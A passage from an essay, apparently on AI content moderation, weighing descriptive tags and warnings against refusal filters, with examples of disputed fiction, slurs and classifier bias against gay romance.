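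The 950 abusive requests that the filter caught would also get through with a click. A warning doesn't make bomb instructions less dangerous, and a label doesn't carry over when someone copies a page of insults into a letter. Nor would tags settle the dispute over sexual stories about children, because tagging the stories means allowing them, and some people believe they are wrong in themselves. Archive of Our Own permits some such fiction with a warning, as Malcolm and Keisha D would presumably want, while OpenAI refuses it in any form.

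When the danger is mainly to the reader, though, tags avoid a lot of argument. Ten gay men who split six to four over whether the host's greeting is hateful would all agree that it contains the slur. A tag can record the word without their having to settle what it means, and the four who dislike the greeting can hide it. This works only for tags that describe what is on the page, because the same men would disagree over a tag like "contains homophobia".

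Labels can also be unfair. If a classifier is more likely to flag sexual content in a story about two men than in one about a man and a woman, the gay romance gets an "explicit" tag and the straight one doesn't, and an app store or a school may hide everything with that tag. Keisha D's complaint about moderators would then apply to labels. But the writer would see the tag, and a tool could let her correct it or ask a person to review it. If the tool instead used a filter that changed the lovers' kiss to holding hands, she might never find out.
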